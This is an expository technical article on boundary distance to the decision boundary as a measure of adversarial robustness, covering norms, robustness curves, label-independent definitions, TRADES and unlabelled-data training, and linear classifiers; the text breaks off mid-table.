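# Distance to the decision boundary as a measure of adversarial robustness

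## The definition of the boundary distance

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example photographs into kinds of animal. Its boundary distance at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that changes the predicted class. Machine learning researchers use this distance to measure adversarial robustness, which is a classifier's resistance to small input changes chosen to alter its output. If the distance is large, no small change alters the class. A small distance means that at least one small change does, though nearly all others of the same size may be harmless.

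A classifier's input is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. For an image, the numbers are the brightness values of its pixels, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of test images, have 28 × 28 pixels, so each digit is a point in 784-dimensional space. The classifier computes a score for each class (usually called a logit in a neural network) and predicts the class with the highest score. F(x) denotes the class that the classifier F predicts for the input x. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the sign of the difference between the two scores, so a single number is enough.

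A decision region is the set of all inputs with the same predicted class. The regions meet at the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie for the highest score. The scores of an ordinary neural network vary continuously with the input, so every continuous path from one region to another passes through a tie. The boundary distance at x is the distance from x to the nearest other region.

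### Norms and adversarial perturbations

A perturbation e is a list of d numbers added to the input x to give x + e. A norm, written ‖e‖, measures its size. The literature mostly uses three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary straight-line length), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is larger. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4, while turning one pixel from black to white has a norm of 1 in all three.

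Interest in the smallest harmful change goes back to two papers from 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by minimizing the detector's score within a maximum distance of the original file. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead chose a wrong class and looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produced it. They called the resulting inputs adversarial examples, and for image classifiers the changes were often too faint to see.

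One comparison in that paper shows why a measure of robustness should use the smallest class-changing perturbation rather than a typical one. On two small MNIST networks with two hidden layers each, adversarial perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, a larger disturbance, caused no errors on the same networks, so testing with random noise would not have revealed their vulnerability.

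### The smallest change of class

The boundary distance is

ρ(x) = inf{‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x)}.

The boundary distance is the infimum of the norms of all perturbations that change the predicted class, meaning the largest number that none of those norms falls below. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined it for two classes and the ℓ2 norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended it to any number of classes, and Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, wrote it as the infimum above. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, call the distance the "robustness radius", and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory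 of deep learning, uses "local robust radius" for the same formula. The formula doesn't use the correct label, since F(x) is whatever the classifier predicts, right or wrong.

The definition uses an infimum because a smallest class-changing perturbation may not exist. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, and that F predicts class A up to and including 1 and class B above 1. At x = 0, every perturbation greater than 1 changes the class, but a perturbation of exactly 1 does not, so the infimum is 1 and there is no minimum. Fawzi and colleagues counted a tie as a change of class, so that the nearest boundary point itself qualifies and a minimum exists. The two definitions can give different distances in the unusual case where two scores touch without crossing, since there is then a tie but no change of class on the far side. The same problem arises in computation. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli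 and colleagues often ends on the boundary itself, so they lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

If a classifier predicts one class everywhere, no perturbation changes its prediction, and ρ(x) = ∞ by convention. The distance ρ(x) is 0 when points of another class lie arbitrarily close to x.

The value of ρ(x) depends on the norm, so a boundary distance means little without its norm. For any perturbation e in d dimensions, ‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖e‖2 ≤ ‖e‖1 ≤ √d · ‖e‖2 ≤ d · ‖e‖∞. The ℓ∞ boundary distance is therefore never larger than the ℓ2 distance, which is never larger than the ℓ1 distance. For MNIST, the ℓ2 distance can be from 1 to 28 times the ℓ∞ distance.

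For a linear classifier, the three distances are in the same proportion at every input, so changing the norm only rescales them. With a curved boundary, the proportion can vary between inputs, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows with a classifier that separates the points above the parabola x₂ = x₁² from those below it. The point (0, −1) has its nearest boundary point at the origin and lies at distance 1 in all three norms. The point (1.21, −0.46) is also at ℓ2 distance 1, but its nearest boundary point, (0.5, 0.25), is 0.71 away in each coordinate, so its ℓ1 distance is 1.41 and its ℓ∞ distance is 0.71. The two points are equally robust in ℓ2, but the first is less robust in ℓ1 and the second in ℓ∞.

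Fawzi and colleagues argued that the right norm depends on the application. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and a change of at most 0.1 per pixel cannot turn one digit into another, which supports using ℓ∞. But the same researchers also drew a basketball, a football and an umbrella in grey so pale on a white background that any two of the pictures differ by less than 0.11 in every pixel. A perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.11 can therefore turn one object into another, and a classifier would be correct to change its prediction.

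They also warned against the common practice of converting an ℓ∞ radius of η to an ℓ2 radius of √d · η. The resulting ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball, but in high dimensions its volume is enormously larger, so it is much more likely to contain problematic images. The two balls have equal volume when the ℓ2 radius is only about 0.48 · √d · η. For MNIST and η = 0.1, that is roughly 1.4 instead of 2.8. Matching volumes is one of several reasonable ways to make the comparison fair, but the example shows how much the choice of conversion can matter.

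The distance also depends on which inputs are permitted. Fawzi and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and Etmann and colleagues let e range over the whole space, so the nearest point of another class may have pixels brighter than white. Szegedy and colleagues required every pixel of x + e to stay between 0 and 1. This restriction removes candidate points, so it can increase the distance but never reduce it.

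For example, an image might have two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5, and a classifier might change its prediction when their sum exceeds 1.8. If pixel values are unlimited, the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary adds 0.2 to each pixel, for a distance of 0.28, but it raises the first pixel to 1.1. If pixel values are capped at 1, the first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so the second has to rise by 0.3, and the ℓ2 distance becomes 0.32. The ℓ∞ distance increases from 0.2 to 0.3. The ℓ1 distance stays at 0.4 because the ℓ1 norm adds the two increases, which still total 0.4. Other kinds of data have stricter limits. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can add content to a PDF file but cannot feasibly remove it.

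### Two inequalities

Two facts about ρ follow from the definition alone, for any norm and any classifier F that predicts at least two classes (which makes ρ finite).

The first is that ρ cannot change faster than the input does: for any two inputs x and x′,

|ρ(x) − ρ(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose first that x and x′ have the same predicted class, and let z be any point of another class. The triangle inequality gives ‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖. The left side is at least ρ(x), so taking the infimum over z on the right gives ρ(x) ≤ ρ(x′) + ‖x − x′‖. Swapping x and x′ gives the same bound on ρ(x′) − ρ(x). If the predicted classes differ, then x′ is a point of a different class from x, so ρ(x) ≤ ‖x − x′‖. Since ρ(x′) ≥ 0, it follows that ρ(x) − ρ(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖, and swapping x and x′ again completes the proof.

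If the boundary distance ρ is 0.5 at one photograph, it is between 0.3 and 0.7 at every photograph within 0.2 of that one. In general, ρ has a Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input) of at most 1, even when the scores rise and fall steeply.

The second inequality concerns two inputs with different predicted classes:

ρ(x) + ρ(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ whenever F(x) ≠ F(x′).

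Every point in the open ball of radius ρ(x) around x has the class F(x), and every point in the open ball of radius ρ(x′) around x′ has the class F(x′). If the two radii added up to more than ‖x − x′‖, the balls would overlap on the line segment between x and x′, and a point in the overlap would have two predicted classes, which is impossible. The sum is less than ‖x − x′‖ when a third class occupies the middle of the segment.

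It follows that the smaller of the two distances is at most half of ‖x − x′‖. So if two examples with different correct labels lie less than 2r apart, no classifier can label both correctly and keep both at least r from its boundary. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) uses the same fact in terms of regions: the sets of points on which a classifier is robust at radius r, one set per class, lie at least 2r apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) calls classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and observes that many real classification tasks have separated classes. For those tasks, the inequality allows a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but doesn't show how to find one.

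Both inequalities still hold when pixels are restricted to the range from 0 to 1, because the straight line between two valid images consists of valid images. With whole-number brightness levels from 0 to 255, the second inequality can fail slightly. If two images differ by one level in one pixel and have different predicted classes, each is at distance 1/255 from a change of class, so the two distances add up to 2/255 although the images are only 1/255 apart. Under one-way restrictions, such as the one on PDF files, neither proof works, because the permitted changes depend on the starting point.

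### From one input to a whole model

The distance ρ is defined for a single input, but comparing classifiers requires a number or a curve for each one. We can ask that a classifier have a large ρ at the inputs that actually occur, which in practice means the images of a test set. Requiring a minimum distance at every possible input would be too strict. As Wang and colleagues observed, only a classifier that always predicts the same class could meet that requirement, since any other has inputs right next to its boundary.

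Fawzi and colleagues and Etmann and colleagues defined the robustness of a classifier as the mean of ρ(x) over the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the mean of ρ(x)/‖x‖ instead. This quotient is the same whether the pixel scale ends at 1 or at 255, but it is higher for a dark image than for a bright one at the same boundary distance, because the dark image has a smaller ‖x‖. Szegedy and colleagues divided the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation by √d, which gives a change per pixel. An average of 0.058 per pixel on MNIST corresponds to an average ℓ2 norm of about 1.6. The figures in different papers can therefore differ greatly even when the classifiers are similar.

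Etmann and colleagues reported medians because a few extreme values had distorted the means. The extreme values came mostly from a crude method that estimated the distance by searching along a single direction.

Five inputs with invented distances show how these summaries differ:

| Input | ρ(x) | ‖x‖ | ρ(x)/‖x‖ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | correct |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | correct |
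| C | 0.8 | 8 | 0.10 | correct |
| D | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 | correct |
| E | 0.9 | 9 | 0.10 | wrong |

The mean distance is 3.9/5 = 0.78, the median is 0.8, and the mean of the quotients is 0.09. Inputs A and B have the same quotient, although B is two and a half times as far from the boundary as A. If a faulty estimate put D at 15 instead of 1.5, the mean would rise to 3.48 and the median would remain 0.8.

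Input E raises a different problem. The classifier mislabels it, and no perturbation smaller than 0.9 changes that label, yet this distance increases the mean.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Robust accuracy at ε takes the correct labels into account. It is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation of size at most ε. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues call essentially the same quantity astuteness and define it using the boundary distance, as the share of inputs with a correct prediction and ρ(x) ≥ ε.

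If the prediction at x is correct and ρ(x) is greater than ε, no perturbation of size ε or less changes the prediction, so x counts towards robust accuracy at ε. If the prediction is correct but ρ(x) is less than ε, some permitted perturbation makes it wrong, so x does not count. An input with a wrong prediction never counts, because it is wrong even with zero perturbation. If ρ(x) equals ε, the result depends on how the classifier treats ties, but for a finite test set this affects only finitely many values of ε. The distance for each input and whether its prediction is correct are therefore enough to calculate robust accuracy at every ε. Robust accuracy at a single ε does not determine the distances, only how many correctly classified inputs lie beyond that threshold.

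Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues proposed such curves in order to free the analysis from an arbitrary choice of threshold. (They plotted the complementary share, the robust error, so their curves rise where these fall.) For the five inputs the curve is a staircase that drops by one fifth at the distance of each correct input:

| Range of ε | Inputs that count | Robust accuracy | Area under this step |
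|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A, B, C, D | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | B, C, D | 60% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | C, D | 40% | 0.12 |
| 0.8 to 1.5 | D | 20% | 0.14 |
| above 1.5 | none | 0% | 0 |

The areas add up to 0.60. That is also the mean distance if E enters with zero in place of 0.9: (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 0)/5 = 0.60. The agreement is no accident. In a test set of n inputs, each correct input adds 1/n to the height of the curve from ε = 0 up to ε = ρ(x), and nothing after that. Its contribution to the area is a strip of height 1/n and length ρ(x), which makes ρ(x)/n, and an incorrect input contributes no strip at all. Adding the strips gives the mean. For a probability distribution instead of a finite test set, the sum becomes an expectation. With s(x) equal to ρ(x) where the prediction is correct and 0 where it is wrong,

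∫₀^∞ P(s(x) > ε) dε = E[s(x)].

Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which does not depend on the correct labels. It gives, for each ε, the share of inputs whose prediction some perturbation of size at most ε can change. The plain mean of ρ(x) over all inputs, including E, is 0.78, and it equals the area between this curve and the 100% line.

The median is also easy to read off as the perturbation size at which the error reaches 50%, the definition used in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018). In the example, robust accuracy falls from 60% to 40% at ε = 0.5, so the median is 0.5 when E is counted at distance zero. This is well below the 0.8 obtained from the distances alone. A paper should make clear which of the two medians it reports.

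Computing the full area requires the curve up to the ε where it reaches zero. If the curve stops earlier, say at ε = 1, the area is the mean of the distances with any distance above 1 counted as 1, which understates the robustness of an input like D. In the example, the area falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

A mean of either kind also does not show the shape of the curve. Suppose a second classifier is correct on all five inputs and has a boundary distance of 0.6 at each. The area under its curve is again 0.60. At ε = 0.5 its robust accuracy is 100%, compared with 40% for the first classifier; at ε = 1 it is 0%, compared with 20%. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) illustrates a similar case with two boundaries, one smooth and one squiggly, that both separate the data perfectly. At a threshold ε, the squiggly boundary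 has no robust errors and the smooth one fails on half of the inputs. At 2ε, the squiggly one fails on all of them, while the smooth one still fails on half.

Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two sets of thresholds with no common member, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower robust error at every threshold in one set and the second has the lower robust error at every threshold in the other. Rankings of real networks also change with ε. Yet of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness that they counted at three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one threshold.

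## Why the definition needs no correct label, and what it leaves out

The boundary distance ρ(x) depends only on where the classifier's prediction changes, so, as Etmann and colleagues noted, researchers can estimate ρ on unlabelled data, provided they can compute it at all. This is useful because labels usually require human work, while unlabelled photographs are plentiful on the web. But ρ(x) therefore gives no information about whether the classifier is right, at x or anywhere around it.

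### Three definitions of a successful perturbation

Other definitions of robustness do use the true class. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction with. Write x′ for the perturbed input x + e and c(x) for the true class of x. A perturbation succeeds

- under the prediction-change definition if F(x′) ≠ F(x),
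- under the corrupted-instance definition if F(x′) ≠ c(x),
- under the error-region definition if F(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Each definition has its own distance, the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds. For prediction change, that distance is ρ(x). For corrupted instances, it is ρ(x) where the prediction is correct and 0 where it is wrong. The robustness curve uses this distance. For the error region, it is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong.

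Suppose that inputs are points on a line and that the true class is positive above 0. A classifier has learned the threshold badly and predicts positive only above 2, so its errors fill the stretch from 0 to 2. The three distances at three inputs are:

| Input | True class | Prediction | Prediction change, ρ(x) | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | negative | negative | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
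| 1.5 | positive | negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | positive | positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 1.5 the prediction is wrong, and moving the input up by slightly more than 0.5 corrects it. The prediction-change definition counts this correction as a successful attack. At −0.5 the prediction is right and ρ is 2.5, which looks robust, but moving the input up by slightly more than 0.5 makes the true class positive while the prediction stays negative. A classifier with the correct threshold would have ρ = 0.5 at this input, one fifth of the faulty classifier's value.

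For a correct prediction there is a simple relation between the distances. Let τ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true class. At any point closer to x than both ρ(x) and τ(x), neither the prediction nor the true class has changed, so the two still agree. If ρ(x) is smaller than τ(x), some perturbation only slightly larger than ρ(x) changes the prediction and leaves the true class alone, which makes an error. If τ(x) is smaller, some perturbation only slightly larger than τ(x) changes the true class and leaves the prediction alone, which is also an error. So whenever the two differ,

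error-region distance = min(ρ(x), τ(x)).

Increasing ρ(x) helps until it reaches τ(x). Beyond that point, the classifier keeps its answer on inputs where the answer should change. If ρ(x) and τ(x) are equal, the nearest error may be farther away or may not exist. A perfect classifier has ρ(x) = τ(x) everywhere, and its ρ(x) may be small. But it makes no errors, so its distance to the error region is infinite, as Diochnos and colleagues emphasize.

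They also show that the definitions coincide when the classifier is correct on the original inputs and small perturbations never change the true class. Much of the literature assumes both conditions. To see how much the definitions can otherwise differ, they study inputs that are random strings of n bits, with distance measured as the number of flipped bits. The true class is "yes" if every bit in some fixed set is 1, and the classifier applies the same kind of rule to its own set. Suppose the true rule uses 5 bits and the classifier's rule uses 100. In a typical input, about half of the classifier's 100 bits are 0, and changing its "no" to "yes" requires flipping every one of those, so the average boundary distance is about 50. Producing an error takes at most 6 flips, because setting the 5 bits of the true rule to 1 makes the true answer "yes" while the classifier usually still answers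 "no". This mismatch is realistic for this problem, because the classic learning algorithm Find-S often returns rules that are much too long.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for general use, but applying it requires knowing the true class of every input that a perturbation can reach. For images, this means asking people to label them.

### Constant classifiers and excessive invariance

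A classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite boundary distance at every input. The usual reply is that distance should be read together with accuracy. The two together are much less likely to mislead, since a constant classifier on ten equally common classes is right only 10% of the time. Robust accuracy combines distance and accuracy in one number.

Even the combined measure, robust accuracy, can rank a constant classifier above a perfect one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the true class alternates on successive intervals of length ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on these inputs, but every input lies within ε of a change of class, so its robust accuracy at ε is 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half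 of the inputs, but no perturbation changes its answer on the other half, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The error-region definition reverses the ranking, since no perturbation can make the perfect classifier wrong.

This example is artificial, and its ε is arguably too large for the problem. With images, though, it is hard to know which ε is too large, and trained networks do ignore changes that matter to people.

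*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an invertible network, whose full output determines the input exactly. The classifier uses only a few of the outputs as class scores and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the ignored outputs from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image had exactly the same scores as the first but looked like the second. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where all 1,000 scores stayed the same. The invertible network had an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network. A gradient-based search found the same failure in ResNet-152, another standard network.

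The perturbations in those experiments had no size limit, so the results provide little information about ρ(x), which depends only on the nearest change of prediction. A tiny perturbation in one direction can change a network's prediction even if a complete change of content in another direction does not. Perturbations smaller than ρ(x) that change the true class are a more direct challenge to ρ as a measure of robustness. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that networks trained to resist small perturbations are more vulnerable to these class-changing ones than networks without that training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the effect with human judges.

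### What people saw in the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had reached large boundary distances. For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm slightly shifted and rotated training images from other classes and picked the one nearest to the digit. One version limited the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm) by copying only parts of the difference between the two images. Another limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

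Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new class. All judges gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Alteration | Share that changed the human label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (about 26 on average in the successes) | 55% |
| At most 0.3 per pixel, by algorithm | 21% |
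| At most 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| At most 0.4 per pixel, by algorithm | 37% |
| At most 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

Robustness research on MNIST routinely used limits of 0.3 and 0.4 on the change to each pixel, but with a limit of 0.4, a person with an image editor can usually turn one digit into another.

The researchers next ran several networks on the alterations that had changed the human label. The table gives the share on which each network agreed with the new label. Two of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which is training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss (the penalty for bad predictions that training tries to reduce). Binary-ABS is another defence.

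| Network | Few pixels changed | At most 0.3 per pixel | At most 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one. Some of these comparisons go beyond the perturbations a defence was meant to resist, such as the 0.4 column for the network trained up to 0.3. They are therefore not fair attacks on the defence, but they still show which networks fail to respond to meaningful changes. The researchers also trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with the human labels fell as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these alterations than an undefended one.

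The clearest result is for a certified network. Another group had published this network with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, its prediction is correct and stays the same under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof therefore establishes a lower bound of 0.4 on the ℓ∞ boundary distance at those digits. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered within this limit, the network's prediction matched the original label 96% of the time and the human judges' label 63% of the time. On the 50 that the researcher had altered by hand, it matched the judges' label 12% of the time. Both rates of agreement with the judges are about what a classifier would score if it always repeated its answer for the original digit. The proof is mathematically correct, but the guaranteed answer is wrong for many of the altered digits.

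### Why accuracy does not expose the problem

Checking accuracy alongside the distance would not have caught this, because all the networks in the comparison above, defended or not, classified 99% of the unaltered digits correctly. Robust accuracy doesn't help either, because it keeps the original label for every perturbed copy, as the corrupted-instance definition does. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, robust accuracy still counts "3" as the correct answer.

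A classifier should be insensitive to some changes in its input. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, found that deep networks strongly tend to ignore features that do not help to tell the classes apart, and that adversarial training exploits this tendency. This becomes a problem when the dataset makes a meaningful feature unnecessary. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a crude feature can predict the class. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8 but predicts that class fairly well in MNIST and withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel. A network that relies on features like this can be accurate on the test set and have large boundary distances, yet still miss a change from one digit to another.

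*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. This argument is limited because the gaps between the examples may contain images that people would assign to another class, and even an infinitely large MNIST might never include those images.

To solve the problem, a different distance measure would have to place every input of x's true class closer to x than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had it could classify every new input correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and using the label of the nearest example.

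Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training worked better, since these changes do not affect how a person reads a digit. The resulting networks agreed with the human judges more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

How much this matters for photographs is less clear, since networks had much smaller boundary distances there at the time. Tramèr and colleagues show two perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 19. One replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while the other is random and hard to see, so no single ℓ2 radius treats both correctly. They also cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual limit for that dataset is only 8/255. The objection is therefore strongest where the claimed distances are large, and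 a value for ρ(x) in those cases needs to be accompanied by some evidence about τ(x).

### Splitting the robust error

Label independence also has practical uses, and one of the most influential is a training method by Zhang and colleagues. They start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The robust error at ε is 100% minus the robust accuracy. It is the sum of the natural error, which is the share of inputs with a wrong prediction, and the boundary error, which is the share with a correct prediction that lie within ε of the decision boundary. In the five-input example from the previous section, at ε = 0.6, input E is misclassified (20%) and inputs A and B are classified correctly but lie within ε of the boundary (40%), so the robust error is 60%.

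The boundary error still uses labels, because it counts only correct predictions. The training method, TRADES, replaces it with a penalty that does not. If f(x) stands for the classifier's scores at x, y for the label and L for a loss that measures disagreement, TRADES minimizes the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x. The left-hand term rewards correct predictions. The penalty on the right compares the classifier with itself and pushes the boundary away from x, whether or not the prediction there is correct. A constant classifier reduces this penalty to its minimum, so the accuracy term is essential. In the example with alternating intervals, the solution does tend to the constant classifier as the weight 1/λ grows.

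This trade-off is milder in real networks. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5. Accuracy against their attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Training with unlabelled images

The penalty needs no labels, so training can apply it to unlabelled images. Two groups tested this independently in 2019. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues observed in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that an earlier adversarially trained network classified 87% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 46% under attack. Most of its failures came from unstable predictions, which unlabelled images can help to correct.

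They tried two approaches. One penalizes any difference between the predictions at x and at x′, much like TRADES. The other trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses its predictions as labels for the rest (pseudo-labels), and then runs adversarial training on everything. A combination of the two worked best:

| Dataset | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images added | With true labels for the added images |
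|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (4,000 labelled, 32,000 added) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers (1,000 labelled, 60,000 added) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

The figures are robust accuracies against a 20-step attack, with ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for SVHN. Nearly all of the benefit came from the images rather than their labels.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reached the same conclusion with pseudo-labels. They removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images and gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy over training on the labelled set alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one point. On CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, against 55.4% for TRADES. Robust training was essential, since ordinary training on the same pseudo-labelled images gave 96.4% ordinary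 accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

It may seem odd that a classifier's own guesses can serve as labels. Carmon and colleagues analysed a simple model in which each input is yμ plus random noise, where the class y is +1 or −1 and μ is a fixed vector. The classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, and θ is the average of label times input over the training data. With pseudo-labels ỹ in place of y,

θ = (average of ỹy) · μ + average of ỹ · noise.

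If 70% of the pseudo-labels are right, the average of ỹy is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This shrinks the useful part of θ without changing its direction, and multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change any predictions. The noise term shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so θ comes to point along μ. In this model, robust classification needs far more inputs than ordinary classification, but no more labels.

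Experiments with wrong labels are consistent with this. Uesato and colleagues made their pseudo-labels worse by training the labelling classifier on fewer images. Robust accuracy barely changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. In a parallel test of ordinary training, accuracy fell by about 0.78 percentage points for each additional percentage point of label error.

The choice of images mattered more. Uesato and colleagues added images from a large uncurated web collection to the full CIFAR-10 training set. A network reached 62.2% robust accuracy against the 20-step attack with 200,000 added images, but only 58.0% with 500,000, which they attribute to a larger share of irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues got good results with 500,000 images from the same collection, so quantity alone is unlikely to be the cause. These figures are from 2019, and researchers have since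 also used images from generative models as extra training data.

### Choosing which inputs to label

The boundary distance can also help to decide which inputs are worth labelling. In active learning, a program repeatedly selects an unlabelled input, a person labels it, and the program retrains the classifier. *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification* (Tong and Koller, 2001) proposed selecting the input closest to the boundary of a linear classifier. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) extended the idea to neural networks. It estimated the distance by the size of the perturbation found by DeepFool, an algorithm from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

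The threshold example shows why this can work. The faulty classifier changes its prediction at 2, so the method selects inputs near 2 for labeling. A person labels the input 1.9 as positive, so the threshold has to move down. Labeling more inputs near the new threshold moves it closer to 0.

Ducoffe and Precioso also add the perturbed copy of each selected input to the training set under the same label, so each human label yields two training examples. This is safe only if the perturbation has not changed the true class. Because the correct label is unknown at selection, choosing inputs by distance also treats those misclassified far from the boundary as safe predictions and leaves them until last for labeling.

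## Linear classifiers and support vector machines

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score, f(x) = w·x + b, and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero and the negative class when it is below. The vector w contains d weights, w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the constant b is the intercept. The decision boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. Because the boundary is flat, a short formula gives the distance to it from any input. Support vector machines (SVMs), a family of classifiers that dates from 1992, choose w and b by maximizing a quantity based on that formula.

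### The distance formula

The formula needs the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖* and defined as the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. It is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. A perturbation of any other size changes the score in proportion, which gives Hölder's inequality:

|w·e| ≤ ‖w‖* · ‖e‖.

A perturbation e changes the score from f(x) to f(x) + w·e. To change the predicted class, it must bring the score to or past zero, so |w·e| must be at least |f(x)|. By Hölder's inequality, ‖e‖ is then at least |f(x)|/‖w‖*.

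Some perturbation reaches the boundary at exactly this size. Take a u of norm 1 with w·u = ‖w‖*, and let

e = −(f(x)/‖w‖*) · u.

This e changes the score by −f(x), which makes it zero, and its norm is |f(x)|/‖w‖*. Any slightly longer perturbation in the same direction crosses the boundary. Therefore, for any w other than zero,

ρ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. For ℓ2, u points along w. For ℓ∞, every entry of u is +1 or −1, matching the sign of the corresponding weight. For ℓ1, u has a single nonzero entry, at the position of the weight with the largest absolute value.

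For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | ρ(x) | Smallest perturbation | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
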